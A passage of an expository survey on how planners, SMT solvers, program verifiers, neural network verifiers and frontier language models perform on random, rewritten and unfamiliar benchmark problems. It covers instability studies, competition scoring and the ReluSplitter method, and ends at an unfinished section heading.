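Rintanen knew which of the 20-variable problems had solutions because a fourth planner, based on decision diagrams, had searched all their reachable states. FF solved nearly all the solvable problems from Model A. LPG failed on about 10% at the hardest settings, where there were roughly twice as many actions as variables. SP solved every problem from Model C and all but two from Model A within the time limit, usually in a fraction of a second. It later solved the other two in 870 and 1,460 seconds.

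With 40 variables, FF's success rate on the hardest Model A problems fell to 4.3%. Even with six actions per variable, where problems are very easy, it was only about 90%. The difficult problems in the standard benchmarks were much larger, with 2,000 or more variables and 40,000 or more actions, according to Rintanen's slides for a talk on the study. Yet FF could solve many problems of that size.

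With 40 or 60 variables, the complete search took too long to count all the solvable problems, so Rintanen divided the number of problems that FF or LPG solved by the number that SP solved. SP scores 100% by definition, but it probably missed some solvable problems, in which case the true rates for FF and LPG are even lower. SP's reported running times also exclude the time taken to write the formulas. Neither point comes close to explaining a drop from nearly 100% to 4.3%.

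Rintanen suggests that FF does badly because it visits states one at a time. When its estimate stops guiding it towards the goal, it may still have an enormous number of states to visit. SP's solver can instead deduce that no plan of a given length has a certain variable true at a certain step, which rules out many states together. FF's shortcut of trying only the suggested actions adds to the problem, because the same misleading estimate produces the suggestions. The older planner HSP, which uses a similar estimate without the shortcut, did better on larger random problems. On easy random problems, FF matched HSP when Rintanen turned the shortcut off.

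SP was also about as fast on the standard benchmarks as planners designed with such problems in mind, and sometimes faster. SP and FF differed greatly on the random problems, but a user who compared them only on the standard benchmarks could have thought them equally capable. SP's results show that a planner can be fast on both kinds of problem.

### Whether random problems resemble real ones

A planner's user can object, as an engineer might about random SAT formulas, that nobody needs to solve random planning problems. Real problems have structure, such as trucks, roads and schedules, and a planner is meant to exploit it. Rintanen replied that good planning techniques remove such structure by treating interchangeable trucks as equivalent and working out the forced consequences of each choice. The search that remains in a hard problem has no further structure to exploit, and it may look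 much like a random problem.

This is a conjecture, since Rintanen didn't reduce any practical problems this way and compare what was left with random ones. Rintanen also acknowledged that some algorithms designed for random SAT formulas are very weak on practical ones, so success on random problems doesn't guarantee success elsewhere either. But this doesn't make the competition results more reliable, because a new application may be no more like the old benchmarks than like a random problem.

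Rieffel, Venturelli and colleagues (2014), in *Parametrized Families of Hard Planning Problems from Phase Transitions*, looked for hard problems with more recognisable structure. In their navigation problems, the planner has to visit every site on a random map exactly once. In their scheduling problems, it has to assign each task one of three time slots so that tasks needing the same resource never clash. They chose the number of connections between sites, or conflicts between tasks, so that the problems were near the point where they change from solvable to unsolvable. These problems had only tens of possible actions, while typical benchmarks have thousands or tens of thousands, but every planner's running time still grew exponentially with problem size.

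The planners' ranking depended on the kind of problem. On the navigation problems, FF and LPG beat M and Mp, two later SAT-based planners by Rintanen. On the scheduling problems, M was clearly the fastest of the four and FF the slowest. Rieffel and colleagues attribute this to whether actions can happen at the same time. A scheduling plan can assign slots to unrelated tasks in a single step, so a SAT-based planner needs to consider only short plans. A navigation plan has to visit sites one by one, so M and Mp may have to rule out many plan lengths before they reach one that works.

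Benchmark designers can also improve the competition domains. In 2021, Álvaro Torralba, Jendrik Seipp and Silvan Sievers introduced Autoscale, which automatically chooses settings such as the number of trucks and parcels so that the problems in a domain gradually get harder. They argued that the existing problem sets covered too narrow a range of difficulty in many domains. Autoscale makes planners easier to tell apart within a domain. But it can't create a kind of difficulty that the domain's rules don't allow, so a domain without local minima still has none when its problems are larger.

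Easy domains are not uniformly easy either. *Fat- and Heavy-Tailed Behavior in Satisficing Planning* (Cohen and Beck, 2018) found heavy-tailed search effort with FF's estimate on competition domains, mostly where resources were plentiful and the typical problem was easy.

### When the plan has to be the shortest

FF accepts any plan that reaches the goal. Some users need the shortest plan, and that requirement can make an easy domain hard. In the Gripper domain, a robot with two hands carries balls from one room to another. FF solved all 20 standard Gripper problems in a few milliseconds. *How Good is Almost Perfect?* (Helmert and Röger, 2008) reports that neither of two leading planners that guarantee a shortest plan could solve more than eight of them within reasonable limits.

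Helmert and Röger tested whether a poor estimate of the distance to the goal might be to blame. They assumed an almost perfect estimate, one that falls short of the true distance by at most a small fixed number of steps, and analysed A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest plans. For each state, A* adds the number of steps taken so far to the estimated number remaining. To guarantee that no shorter plan exists, it must examine every state whose total is below the length of the shortest plan.

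With 16 balls, the shortest plan takes 47 steps and the robot can reach 10,092,544 states. By Helmert and Röger's formula, A* must examine at least 5,046,269 of them, about half, if its estimate is one step too low. If the estimate is three steps too low, A* must examine all but 34, which makes it no better than a search with no estimate.

The number is so large because the balls are interchangeable. The robot can carry them two at a time in any order, so every way of dividing 16 balls that puts an even number in each room lies on some shortest plan, and A* can't rule these states out. The divisions with odd numbers lie on plans only two steps longer, so A* can't rule out most of those either if its estimates are slightly less accurate. FF follows one order and doesn't have to consider the others.

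Helmert and Röger proved similar results for problems about elevators and stacks of blocks. In both, the number of states that A* must examine grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Their results don't apply to SAT-based planners, or to planners that recognise symmetry, which could treat the balls as identical and record only how many are in each room. But for A* and similar algorithms, the results show that FF's speed at finding a plan is a poor guide to how much computation it takes to rule out a shorter one.

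### Language models on renamed problems

Until recently, language models did badly at classical planning. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested newer models on eight domains from the 2023 competition. They generated 45 new problems for each domain, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. A separate program checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes per problem on one processor core, and each model had one attempt without access to other software.

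They also made a second version of each problem, replacing all the names of actions, objects and properties with random strings. This doesn't change the underlying problem, since the same plan works under the new names. The classical planners score the same on both versions because they don't use the names' meanings. The table gives some results from a 2026 revision of the paper.

| Planner or model | Solved with normal names (of 360) | Solved with random names (of 360) |
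|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer problems when the names changed, and DeepSeek-R1 solved about 40% fewer. Both models had therefore been relying partly on words such as "truck" and "load". Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only about 6% fewer, but it wrote much longer chains of reasoning.

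Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning showed Corrêa and colleagues that it regularly recognised four of the eight renamed domains, including a puzzle about pushing boxes, by their structure. It never recognised the other four. With random names, it solved seven fewer problems in each group, so its remaining success doesn't seem to depend on recognising the domain. All eight domains came from a published competition, so the experiment tested new problems and new names but not a new kind of domain.

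Gemini's lead over Scorpion Maidu also depends on which domains the benchmark includes. Gemini solved 89 of the 90 problems about making sandwiches and collecting spanners, while Scorpion Maidu solved 53. Across the other six domains, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 problems and Gemini solved 156. Gemini did especially badly on planning the movements of planetary rovers, solving 16 of 45 problems compared with Scorpion Maidu's 31.

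### Proving that no plan exists

All these comparisons score planners mostly on finding plans, which in a safety check means finding faults. Anyone can confirm a plan by carrying out its actions one by one, as the checking program did for the language models. But showing that a system is safe requires proof that no plan reaches the bad state, and a planner that stops without finding such a plan hasn't proved that none exists.

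FF can sometimes prove with little computation that a problem has no solution. Its relaxed version of the problem ignores the harmful effects of actions, which only makes goals easier to reach, so if the relaxed problem has no solution, neither does the real one. For instance, if no action brings a parcel to Paris, no relaxed plan can deliver it there. But a relaxed plan can exist when a real one doesn't. In the relaxed problem, a truck never uses up its fuel, so FF can find a relaxed plan for a journey that the real truck couldn't complete.

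According to Rintanen, neither FF nor LPG had a general and effective way to show that no plan exists. FF has to search every state it can reach, which is practical only when there are few of them, and LPG's local search can't prove that a problem has no solution. SP had no such method either because, like basic bounded model checking, it rules out only plans up to the length it has tried. The planner based on decision diagrams could determine whether a plan exists, and it took up to about two minutes on problems with 20 variables. Its time grew in proportion to the number of reachable states. With 40 variables there can be about a million times as many, so at the same rate it could need about four years.

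Rieffel and colleagues measured how including unsolvable problems in a test set affects planners' speed. They said existing benchmarks never included such problems. On their scheduling problems, they compared each planner's median time on the full set with its median on the solvable problems alone. Leaving out the unsolvable problems made M about 10 times faster, FF and Mp about 1,000 times faster, and LPG about 100,000 times faster, which moved LPG up to second place. On the navigation problems, no planner became more than about 10 times faster, so the extra time that unsolvable problems took depended on the kind of problem.

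## Program verifiers on rewritten queries and unfamiliar code

The main purpose of a program verifier is to prove that a bad state is unreachable, which FF and LPG have no general way to do. A verifier takes a program's code and a specification and tries to show that no input makes the program violate the specification. Researchers have tested how well verifiers handle change by rewriting queries the verifiers could already solve and by running the verifiers on neural network code.

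### From a program to a query

Suppose a function takes a whole number x ≥ 0 and returns r = x + 1, and its specification requires r > 0. The verifier turns this into a query with three assertions: x ≥ 0, r = x + 1, and r ≤ 0. The last one negates the requirement, so any values that satisfy all three are a counterexample. No such values exist, so the function meets its specification. But if the program stores numbers in 32 bits and wraps round from 2,147,483,647 to −2,147,483,648, x = 2,147,483,647 is a counterexample. The query therefore has to use the same kind of arithmetic as the program.

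Verifiers send these queries to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which combines a SAT solver with procedures for theories such as arithmetic. *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability* (Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three assertions: x < 0, y < 0, and (x + y > 0 or x·y < 0). The SAT solver treats each comparison as a true/false variable. It first sets x + y > 0 to true, but the arithmetic procedure finds a contradiction because two negative numbers can't have a positive sum. The solver then sets that comparison to false, which forces x·y < 0 to be true, and the arithmetic procedure finds a contradiction again. No choices remain, so the query is unsatisfiable.

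Queries from large programs often include thousands of background facts about the programming language and other parts of the program. Many of these facts hold for every value of some variable. The solver can't try every value, so it uses patterns to decide when to apply each fact. No method can decide every query of this kind, even with unlimited time, so these verifiers are incomplete. The solver may run until the timeout, or stop early and return "unknown".

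### Rewriting queries from finished projects

Developers of verified software sometimes find that a proof fails after they rename a variable or move a function. In *Mariposa*, Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2023) measured how common this is. Their tool renames a query's symbols, reorders its assertions, or changes the seed for the solver's random choices, none of which affects the correct answer.

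They tested the solver Z3 on 17,043 queries from six finished projects. They used each of the three methods to make 60 versions of every query and allowed 60 seconds per version. They called a query stable if at least 95% of its versions succeeded, unsolvable if fewer than 5% did, and unstable if the share was in between or the three methods disagreed. The table gives the results for the newest Z3 release at the time.

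| Project | Queries | Unstable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Komodo, security software, written in Dafny | 2,054 | 103 | 5.0% |
| Komodo, partly rewritten with Serval | 773 | 4 | 0.5% |
| VeriBetrKV, a data store, original version | 5,325 | 155 | 2.9% |
| VeriBetrKV, version with a different treatment of memory | 5,600 | 175 | 3.1% |
| DICE*, a start-up protocol for computers | 1,536 | 12 | 0.8% |
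| vWasm, a compiler | 1,755 | 4 | 0.2% |

Just over 2.6% of the queries (453) were unstable. This is enough to disrupt a project, because a program counts as verified only if all its queries succeed. But instability doesn't produce false proofs, since a failed version ends in a timeout or "unknown". In the two projects that Zhou and colleagues tested with time limits of up to 150 seconds, the share of unstable queries stayed about the same.

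The original queries didn't benefit from a lucky order, as the hole10 file did. In the Dafny version of Komodo, the time for an original query was generally within 50% of the median for its rewritten versions. But the projects were fitted to particular versions of Z3. Only 60 of the 453 unstable queries were unstable on the version that the project's developers had used. Zhou and colleagues also examined 285 queries that became unstable between two releases of Z3. Two small changes, out of 1,453 made to Z3's code between those releases, accounted for 192 of these queries. Both affected how Z3 orders the parts of an "or" statement.

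Switching solvers had a much larger effect. The solver cvc5 couldn't read the Dafny queries until Zhou and colleagues converted them, and even then it solved only about 14% of the Komodo queries.

Later measurements on projects written in Verus, a newer verification tool, showed less instability. Shah, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Instability Track for SMT-COMP*, found that 1% of queries were unstable. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) reported no unstable queries among 363 from one Verus project and five among 1,472 from another. All these figures come from finished code, and developers usually repair the most troublesome proofs before they publish.

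Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, tested both solvers on queries from other sources: bounded model checking, symbolic execution (which works out what a program does along each path through its code), and SMT-COMP, the annual competition for SMT solvers. They created versions of each query by reordering only its assertions, and allowed 20 minutes per version. They called a query unstable if only some versions timed out, or if the standard deviation of the running times was at least as large as their mean. The table shows the share of unstable queries, where "hard" means that at least one solver had timed out on the query.

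| Source of queries | Z3, random sample | cvc5, random sample | Z3, hard queries | cvc5, hard queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded model checking | 8% | 6% | 29% | 9% |
| Symbolic execution | 0% | 9% | 1% | 7% |
| SMT-COMP | 5% | 6% | 14% | 12% |

Each figure comes from only 100 to 150 queries, so differences of a few points mean little. Selecting hard queries also favours unstable ones, because a single unlucky order can make a query qualify as hard.

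### Whether instability can be repaired

Much of the instability comes from assertions that the proof doesn't need. *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification* (Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues, 2024) found that a proof typically uses less than 4% of a query's assertions. Keeping only those made 78% of the unstable queries stable. Nobody knows in advance which assertions a new proof will need, so the paper's tool, Shake, keeps the ones most closely linked to the goal through shared symbols. It reduced instability by 29% for Z3 and 41% for cvc5.

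Amrollahi, Preiner and colleagues (*Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization*, 2024) instead put each query into a standard form so that equivalent versions look alike. In their tests, this made running times more consistent. But Zhou, Shah and colleagues (*Cazamariposas*, 2025) report that on the Mariposa queries, this method reduced instability by 20% in one project but raised it by 76% in another and by 4% overall. Their own tool compares successful and failed versions of a query to find facts that the solver applied too often or too rarely. It repaired 70% of 615 unstable queries, usually by changing how the solver handles a single fact.

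Researchers disagree about whether instability is unavoidable. Amrollahi and colleagues attribute it to computational complexity, because a small change can send the solver down an exponentially longer search path. Cebeci and colleagues suspect that most of it comes from ordinary engineering problems. Of the 11 unstable queries they studied, they traced six to bugs in Z3, two to unsuitable settings, and three to patterns that didn't work as users expected. Three of the queries had timed out in every version that Mariposa made, but Z3 solved them in under a second once the bugs were fixed, so a timeout can come from a bug even when the query is easy. Cebeci and colleagues didn't choose the queries systematically, so they can't say how common such causes are.

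### Scrambling in the SMT solver competition

SMT-COMP takes its queries from a public library, so a solver could cheat by looking up the known answers. SMT-COMP scrambles the queries to make this harder, whereas Biere and Heule scrambled SAT formulas to make comparisons more robust.

Weber's *Scrambling and Descrambling SMT-LIB Benchmarks* showed that the scrambling method in use since 2011 didn't hide the original query. Amrollahi and colleagues explain that it renamed symbols without reordering them, so a program could quickly reduce all scrambled versions of a query to the same form. Weber proposed a stronger method that is as hard to undo as solving graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two graphs are the same apart from the names of their nodes.

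SMT-COMP's published rules also make the scrambling hard to predict. Teams submit numbers used in the scrambling, and the random seed depends on the opening value of a New York stock index after the deadline for final solvers.

This kind of scrambling isn't meant to measure stability. Shah and colleagues have proposed a separate track that would test solvers on many versions of each query. One score they suggest is the number of queries a solver answers stably minus the number on which it is unstable.

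### Choosing a solver from features of the query

Some tools try to predict which method will work on a new instance. *Predicting SMT Solver Performance for Software Verification* (Healy, Monahan and Power, 2017) describes Where4, which chooses among eight SMT solvers. Where4 first gives one generally strong solver a short time to try to prove the goal. If that fails, it counts features of the goal, such as how often each logical operator appears, and a trained model uses them to predict how well each solver will do. Where4 then tries the solvers in order, starting with the one predicted to do best.

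The best single solver proved 632 of 1,048 goals, while choosing the right solver for each goal would have proved 837. In cross-validation, the chosen model closed nearly two-thirds of the gap in average time between trying solvers in a random order and trying them in the best order. All the goals came from 128 example programs supplied with one verification system, and Healy and colleagues assumed these programs were representative. The same features might predict a poor order on a different kind of program, although a bad prediction would only add time if the solvers are sound.

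### SV-COMP and the code of neural networks

SV-COMP is the largest annual competition for software verifiers. Its public collection contains tens of thousands of C programs, ranging from small tests to device drivers. In one large category, each program contains a call to an error function, and the verifier must determine whether any input can lead to that call. In the 2024 competition, a verifier gained two points for a correct proof of safety and one for a correctly reported fault. It lost 16 points for a false alarm and 32 for a false proof, and an answer of "unknown" scored zero. The rules also required evidence that other tools could check.

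*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) introduces NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 examples of neural network code in this format. They range from single mathematical functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters, and 450 are safe. Manino and colleagues established the right answers in advance, for instance by testing every possible 32-bit input or by building a network with a known property.

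Rounding can make a network's code behave differently from the mathematical function it implements. The function x / (|x| + 1), which some networks use, never decreases as x rises in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, it gives 0.9375 for x = 15 and about 0.93749994 for a slightly larger x. Dedicated neural network verifiers usually assume exact arithmetic, so they would miss this decrease.

Manino and colleagues ran eight verifiers with their 2024 competition settings and a limit of 900 seconds of processor time per example.

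| Verifier | Correct | Wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 903 |

On average, the verifiers were right on 11% of the examples and wrong on 3%. Under the 2024 points system without its evidence requirement, CBMC would score −1,499 despite having the most correct answers, while ESBMC would score 238. PeSCo's errors were the most serious because it reported ten unsafe programs as safe. The other errors were all false alarms.

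Many of the false alarms came from mathematical functions such as the exponential, which CBMC often treats as returning an arbitrary number. When Manino and colleagues supplied code for these functions, CBMC's errors fell from 121 to 25 and Pinaka's from 82 to 5. But the same code raised PeSCo's errors from 10 to 45 and CPAChecker's from 0 to 17.

Size was another obstacle. The average verifier correctly solved 42% of the examples that contain a single network layer. Of the 331 examples adapted from a competition for neural network verifiers, CBMC solved 80 and the other seven verifiers solved none.

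### Learning a new domain or fixing known examples

An earlier version, NeuroCodeBench 1.0, became part of SV-COMP's collection before the 2024 competition. Developers could study the examples and change their verifiers beforehand, and wrong verdicts on those examples fell sharply. Some developers told Manino and colleagues that they had fixed many errors in direct response to the benchmark. Because developers had seen the examples, this improvement alone doesn't establish whether the verifiers had become better at neural network code in general.

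Version 2.0 is a better test because it adds 305 examples that are newer than the verifiers Manino and colleagues ran. ESBMC made no errors on the new examples. All ten of PeSCo's false proofs were in a new category of networks that encode SAT formulas, where CBMC also gave 24 false alarms. CBMC made errors in older categories too, so its developers hadn't fully tuned it even to the examples they knew.

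ESBMC seems to have improved because its developers fixed a general fault. On the 912 examples, the 2023 version gave 436 correct and 295 wrong verdicts, while the 2024 version gave 162 correct and none wrong. Manino and colleagues, who all help develop ESBMC, traced a surge in wrong verdicts from 2022 to a mistake in its induction code. NeuroCodeBench 1.0 had exposed this mistake, which was not specific to neural networks.

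Many of the earlier correct verdicts were probably luck. The 2023 version labelled 555 examples safe and was right about 345 of them (62%), while labelling every example safe would have been right 49% of the time. The repair therefore made ESBMC more trustworthy, but it isn't evidence that ESBMC could analyse more neural network code than before.

Later versions of ESBMC didn't improve steadily. The 2025 version gave 231 correct verdicts and 10 wrong ones, all false proofs. NeuroCodeBench 2.0 joined SV-COMP's collection for the 2026 competition, but that year's version solved only 114 examples, with no errors. Across the verifiers, Manino and colleagues found a smaller improvement than after the first release. Running each verifier's 2023 and 2024 versions on just the 305 new examples would show more directly how much of the first improvement carried over to unfamiliar code.

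## Neural network verifiers and the networks they are tested on

Dedicated neural network verifiers analyse a network's mathematical function instead of its code, and they do much better on whole networks than general program verifiers do. Their running time depends less on the network's size than on how many of its neurons can switch between on and off for the inputs being checked. Developers can train a network so that few neurons switch. Rewriting a network in a simple way can increase that number without changing any of its outputs.

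### Bounds and branches

A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, then adds the results and a constant to get a sum, z. It then applies an activation function to z. Most verifiers focus on the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. A ReLU neuron is on if z is positive and off otherwise.

A verifier receives a network, a range for each input value and a condition on the outputs. It has to prove that the outputs meet the condition for every combination of input values within those ranges, or find a combination for which they don't. For image classifiers, the usual property is local robustness, meaning that changing each pixel of a particular image by up to a small amount ε never changes the network's answer.

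Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, two neurons a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x), and the output y = a + b. An engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The claim is true because y is the absolute value of x, which is at most 1.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, works forward through the network and calculates a range for each neuron. Here a and b both lie between 0 and 1, so y must lie between 0 and 2. This range is too wide to prove the property, because the method treats a and b as independent and allows both to be 1 at once.

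Linear bound propagation replaces the fixed limits with straight lines. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never exceeds (x + 1)/2, the line that joins its values at the two ends. Similarly, b never exceeds (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds the two lines, the x terms cancel, giving y ≤ 1, which proves the property.

Branching also works here. If x is at least 0, b is 0 and y equals x. If x is below 0, a is 0 and y equals −x. In both cases y is at most 1. Once the verifier has fixed which neurons are on, the network is linear and simple bounds are exact.

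In a deep network, the bounds become looser from layer to layer, as König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) explain in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*. Many verifiers therefore combine bounds with branching in a method called branch-and-bound:

1. Calculate bounds on the output.
2. If they prove the property, stop.
3. Otherwise, split the problem into parts, either by fixing a neuron as on or off or by dividing the range of an input.
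4. Repeat these steps for each part.

The verifier α,β-CROWN follows this scheme. It adjusts the slopes of its lines to get the tightest bounds it can and uses each on/off decision to tighten them further. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), the verifier can process tens of thousands of subproblems at once on a graphics processor.

None of this avoids the worst case, because verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Fixing which neurons are on and which are off makes the network a linear function, and linear programming can then check in polynomial time whether any input that produces this pattern violates the property. A pattern that contains a violation is therefore a short certificate that the property fails. The problem is at least as hard as SAT because a ReLU network can encode any SAT formula.

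### Stable neurons and the ACAS Xu networks

A network with k ReLU neurons has up to 2ᵏ on/off patterns, but the verifier doesn't need to split many of the neurons into separate on and off cases. Suppose x₁ lies between 1 and 4, and x₂ between 1 and 2. The sum inside the neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1) is then between 3 and 7, so the neuron is always on and the verifier can treat it as plain addition. Researchers call a neuron stable if it stays on, or stays off, for every input being checked. If x₁ could be as low as −6, the sum could fall to −4 and the same neuron would be unstable.

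A network with 300 neurons, 100 of them unstable, can be harder to verify than a network with a million neurons, 20 of them unstable. The smaller network has up to about 10³⁰ patterns to consider, and the larger one has up to about a million. A verifier may need to check far fewer, since one good bound can rule out many patterns together.

ACAS Xu, the best-known benchmark in the field, consists of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has five inputs, 300 neurons in six layers, and five outputs. Guy Katz and colleagues used them in 2017 to test Reluplex, an early verifier. Researchers check four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, which makes 186 instances.

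The original running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three verifiers have now settled all 186 instances, with a limit of 116 seconds each, proving 139 properties and refuting 47. Part of this progress comes from better hardware and algorithms, but developers have also had nine years to work on the same 45 networks.

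Another benchmark in the 2026 competition uses VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, compared with about 13,000 in an ACAS Xu network. α,β-CROWN proved all of the benchmark's 18 properties. Some allow only a single pixel to change, which probably leaves most neurons stable. The range of inputs may matter more than the parameter count, so this result doesn't show that verifiers can handle any network of this size.

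### Training a network to suit the verifier

Developers can train networks to have more stable neurons. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) added a training penalty for neurons whose bounds lie on both sides of zero. If such a penalty reduced the number of unstable neurons from 40 to 20, the maximum number of patterns would fall from about a trillion to about a million.

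In the terms used for SAT benchmarks, this deliberately creates shared structure. The engineer changes the system to suit the tool, which makes sense when the people training the network want the check to succeed. But verification times for such a network are a poor guide to those for a network trained only for accuracy.

Certified training goes further by including a verifier's bounds in the training objective, but the resulting networks can still be slow to check. Konstantin Kaulen trained six such networks for a benchmark in the 2026 competition and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. In the table, "certified" means that the network classified the image correctly and the verifier proved that classification robust.

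| Images and largest pixel change | Network | Correct | Certified | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

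In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 checks timed out, using about 35 days of computing time without producing an answer. Widening the network more than doubled the timeouts in the first pair but made no difference in the second, so width alone doesn't predict computing time.

The timeouts also make it impossible to tell which network in the first pair is more robust. The narrower one has the higher certified share, 66.04% against 60.28%. But if every undecided image turned out to be robust, the shares would be 72.62% for the narrower network and 74.61% for the wider one.

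Kaulen chose 60 of these checks for the competition, ten from each network. Three of every ten had timed out, compared with about 5% of all the checks. The selection therefore works against the usual bias towards instances that tools can solve, and the results don't represent a typical success rate. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60, and NeuralSAT, which placed fourth overall, solved 20.

### Making stable neurons unstable

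If stability makes networks easy to verify, removing it should make them harder to verify. *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (Li and Nguyen, 2025) tests this with ReluSplitter, a program that replaces stable neurons with small groups of neurons that compute exactly the same value.

Their example contains the neuron n₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1), whose sum lies between 3 and 7. ReluSplitter chooses an offset inside that range, here 4.5, and subtracts it from the sum. It then builds three neurons:

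- n₁ₐ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3.5), which measures how far the sum is above 4.5.
- n₁ᵦ = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 3.5), which measures how far the sum is below 4.5.
- n₁ₘ = ReLU(n₁ₐ − n₁ᵦ + 4.5), which puts the original value back together.

For x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, the original neuron gives 6. In the new version, n₁ₐ is 1.5 and n₁ᵦ is 0, so n₁ₘ is also 6. For x₁ = x₂ = 1, the original gives 3. In the new version, n₁ₐ is 0 and n₁ᵦ is 1.5, so n₁ₘ is also 3.

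The sum inside n₁ₐ ranges from −1.5 to 2.5 and the sum inside n₁ᵦ from −2.5 to 1.5, so both neurons are unstable. The network already had two unstable neurons, so the change raises the number of possible branches from 2² = 4 to 2⁴ = 16. At least half of these are impossible or trivial, because n₁ₐ and n₁ᵦ are never on together and are both off only when the original sum is exactly 4.5. A verifier has to work this out before it can skip those branches.

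The change also loosens the bounds. Before the change, the verifier could carry the exact expression x₁ + x₂ + 1 into the next layer. Even with well-chosen slopes, straight-line bounds on n₁ₐ and n₁ᵦ guarantee only that the rebuilt value is within about 0.94 of the true one. Splitting on one of the two neurons recovers the exact value, but the verifier may have to do this for every neuron that ReluSplitter replaced.

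The new network is also larger, and its size alone could slow a verifier. Li and Nguyen therefore made a control version of each network with the same number of extra neurons but no extra instability. For the example neuron, the control could use ReLU(0.4(x₁ + x₂ + 1)) and ReLU(0.6(x₁ + x₂ + 1)). Both are always on, and they add up to the original value.

They started with instances from four benchmarks that verifiers could solve within 60 or 120 seconds, and allowed three times as long for the changed versions. They ran everything five times and used the median time. A slowdown of 0 means the changed version took as long as the original, and 1 means it took twice as long. The table shows the results for two of the four verifiers.

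| Benchmark | Verifier | Control, average | ReluSplitter, average | ReluSplitter, median | ReluSplitter, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | α,β-CROWN | −0.07 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| ACAS Xu | NeuralSAT | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.19 | 5.72 |
| MNIST_FC | α,β-CROWN | 0.07 | 11.61 | 0.10 | 148.78 |
| MNIST_FC | NeuralSAT | 0.11 | 5.39 | 0.29 | 65.16 |
| Oval21 | α,β-CROWN | 0.12 | 1.99 | 0.87 | 25.16 |
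| Oval21 | NeuralSAT | 0.11 | 8.83 | 1.63 | 44.52 |
| SRI_ResNet | α,β-CROWN | 3.05 | 6.23 | 0.06 | 185.23 |
| SRI_ResNet | NeuralSAT | 0.07 | 3.94 | 0.88 | 78.40 |

On MNIST_FC, a set of networks that recognise handwritten digits, α,β-CROWN's slowdown averaged 11.61, compared with 0.07 for the control, so size explains almost none of the effect. But α,β-CROWN's median slowdown was 0.10, so half of the 41 instances took at most about 10% longer. One instance took about 150 times as long as before and accounts for nearly a third of the average.

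Li and Nguyen explain that many of the starting instances were trivial. On these, the verifier spends most of its time starting up and loading files, so extra branching hardly affects the total runtime. The largest slowdowns are probably underestimated, because runs stopped at the timeout. On Oval21 and SRI_ResNet, 55 of the changed instances had timed out for α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT. When Li and Nguyen reran them with a 20-minute limit, only 7 were solved.

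α,β-CROWN barely slowed down on ACAS Xu, where its average time even fell slightly. Start-up time may again hide part of the effect. Another likely reason is that these networks have only five inputs, so a verifier can divide the input ranges instead of splitting on neurons. The number of unstable neurons then matters less. Marabou, another verifier, had an average slowdown of 1.84 on the same networks.

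The SRI_ResNet results are harder to interpret. α,β-CROWN's average slowdown on the control versions was 3.05, and it timed out on some of them even though it quickly solved the corresponding original and ReluSplitter versions. Something other than instability must have caused those timeouts. Without the control, Li and Nguyen would have attributed the whole slowdown of 6.23 to unstable neurons.

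All four verifiers could solve the original MNIST_FC instances, but their results differed on the changed versions. NeuralSAT solved all 41, while nnenum timed out on one, α,β-CROWN on three and Marabou on 13. No verifier gave contradictory answers to different versions of an instance, although nnenum sometimes crashed.

A ReluSplitter benchmark in the 2026 competition contained 120 instances, including original and changed networks. α,β-CROWN and another verifier, Vibecheck, solved all of them. This set differs from the one in the 2025 experiments, so the results don't show directly how much the verifiers improved. A verifier could also be programmed to recognise pairs like n₁ₐ and n₁ᵦ, whose weights are opposite in sign, and merge them again. Testing the verifiers on a new kind of rewriting would show whether they had become better at handling instability in general.

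### A competition that its entrants help to design

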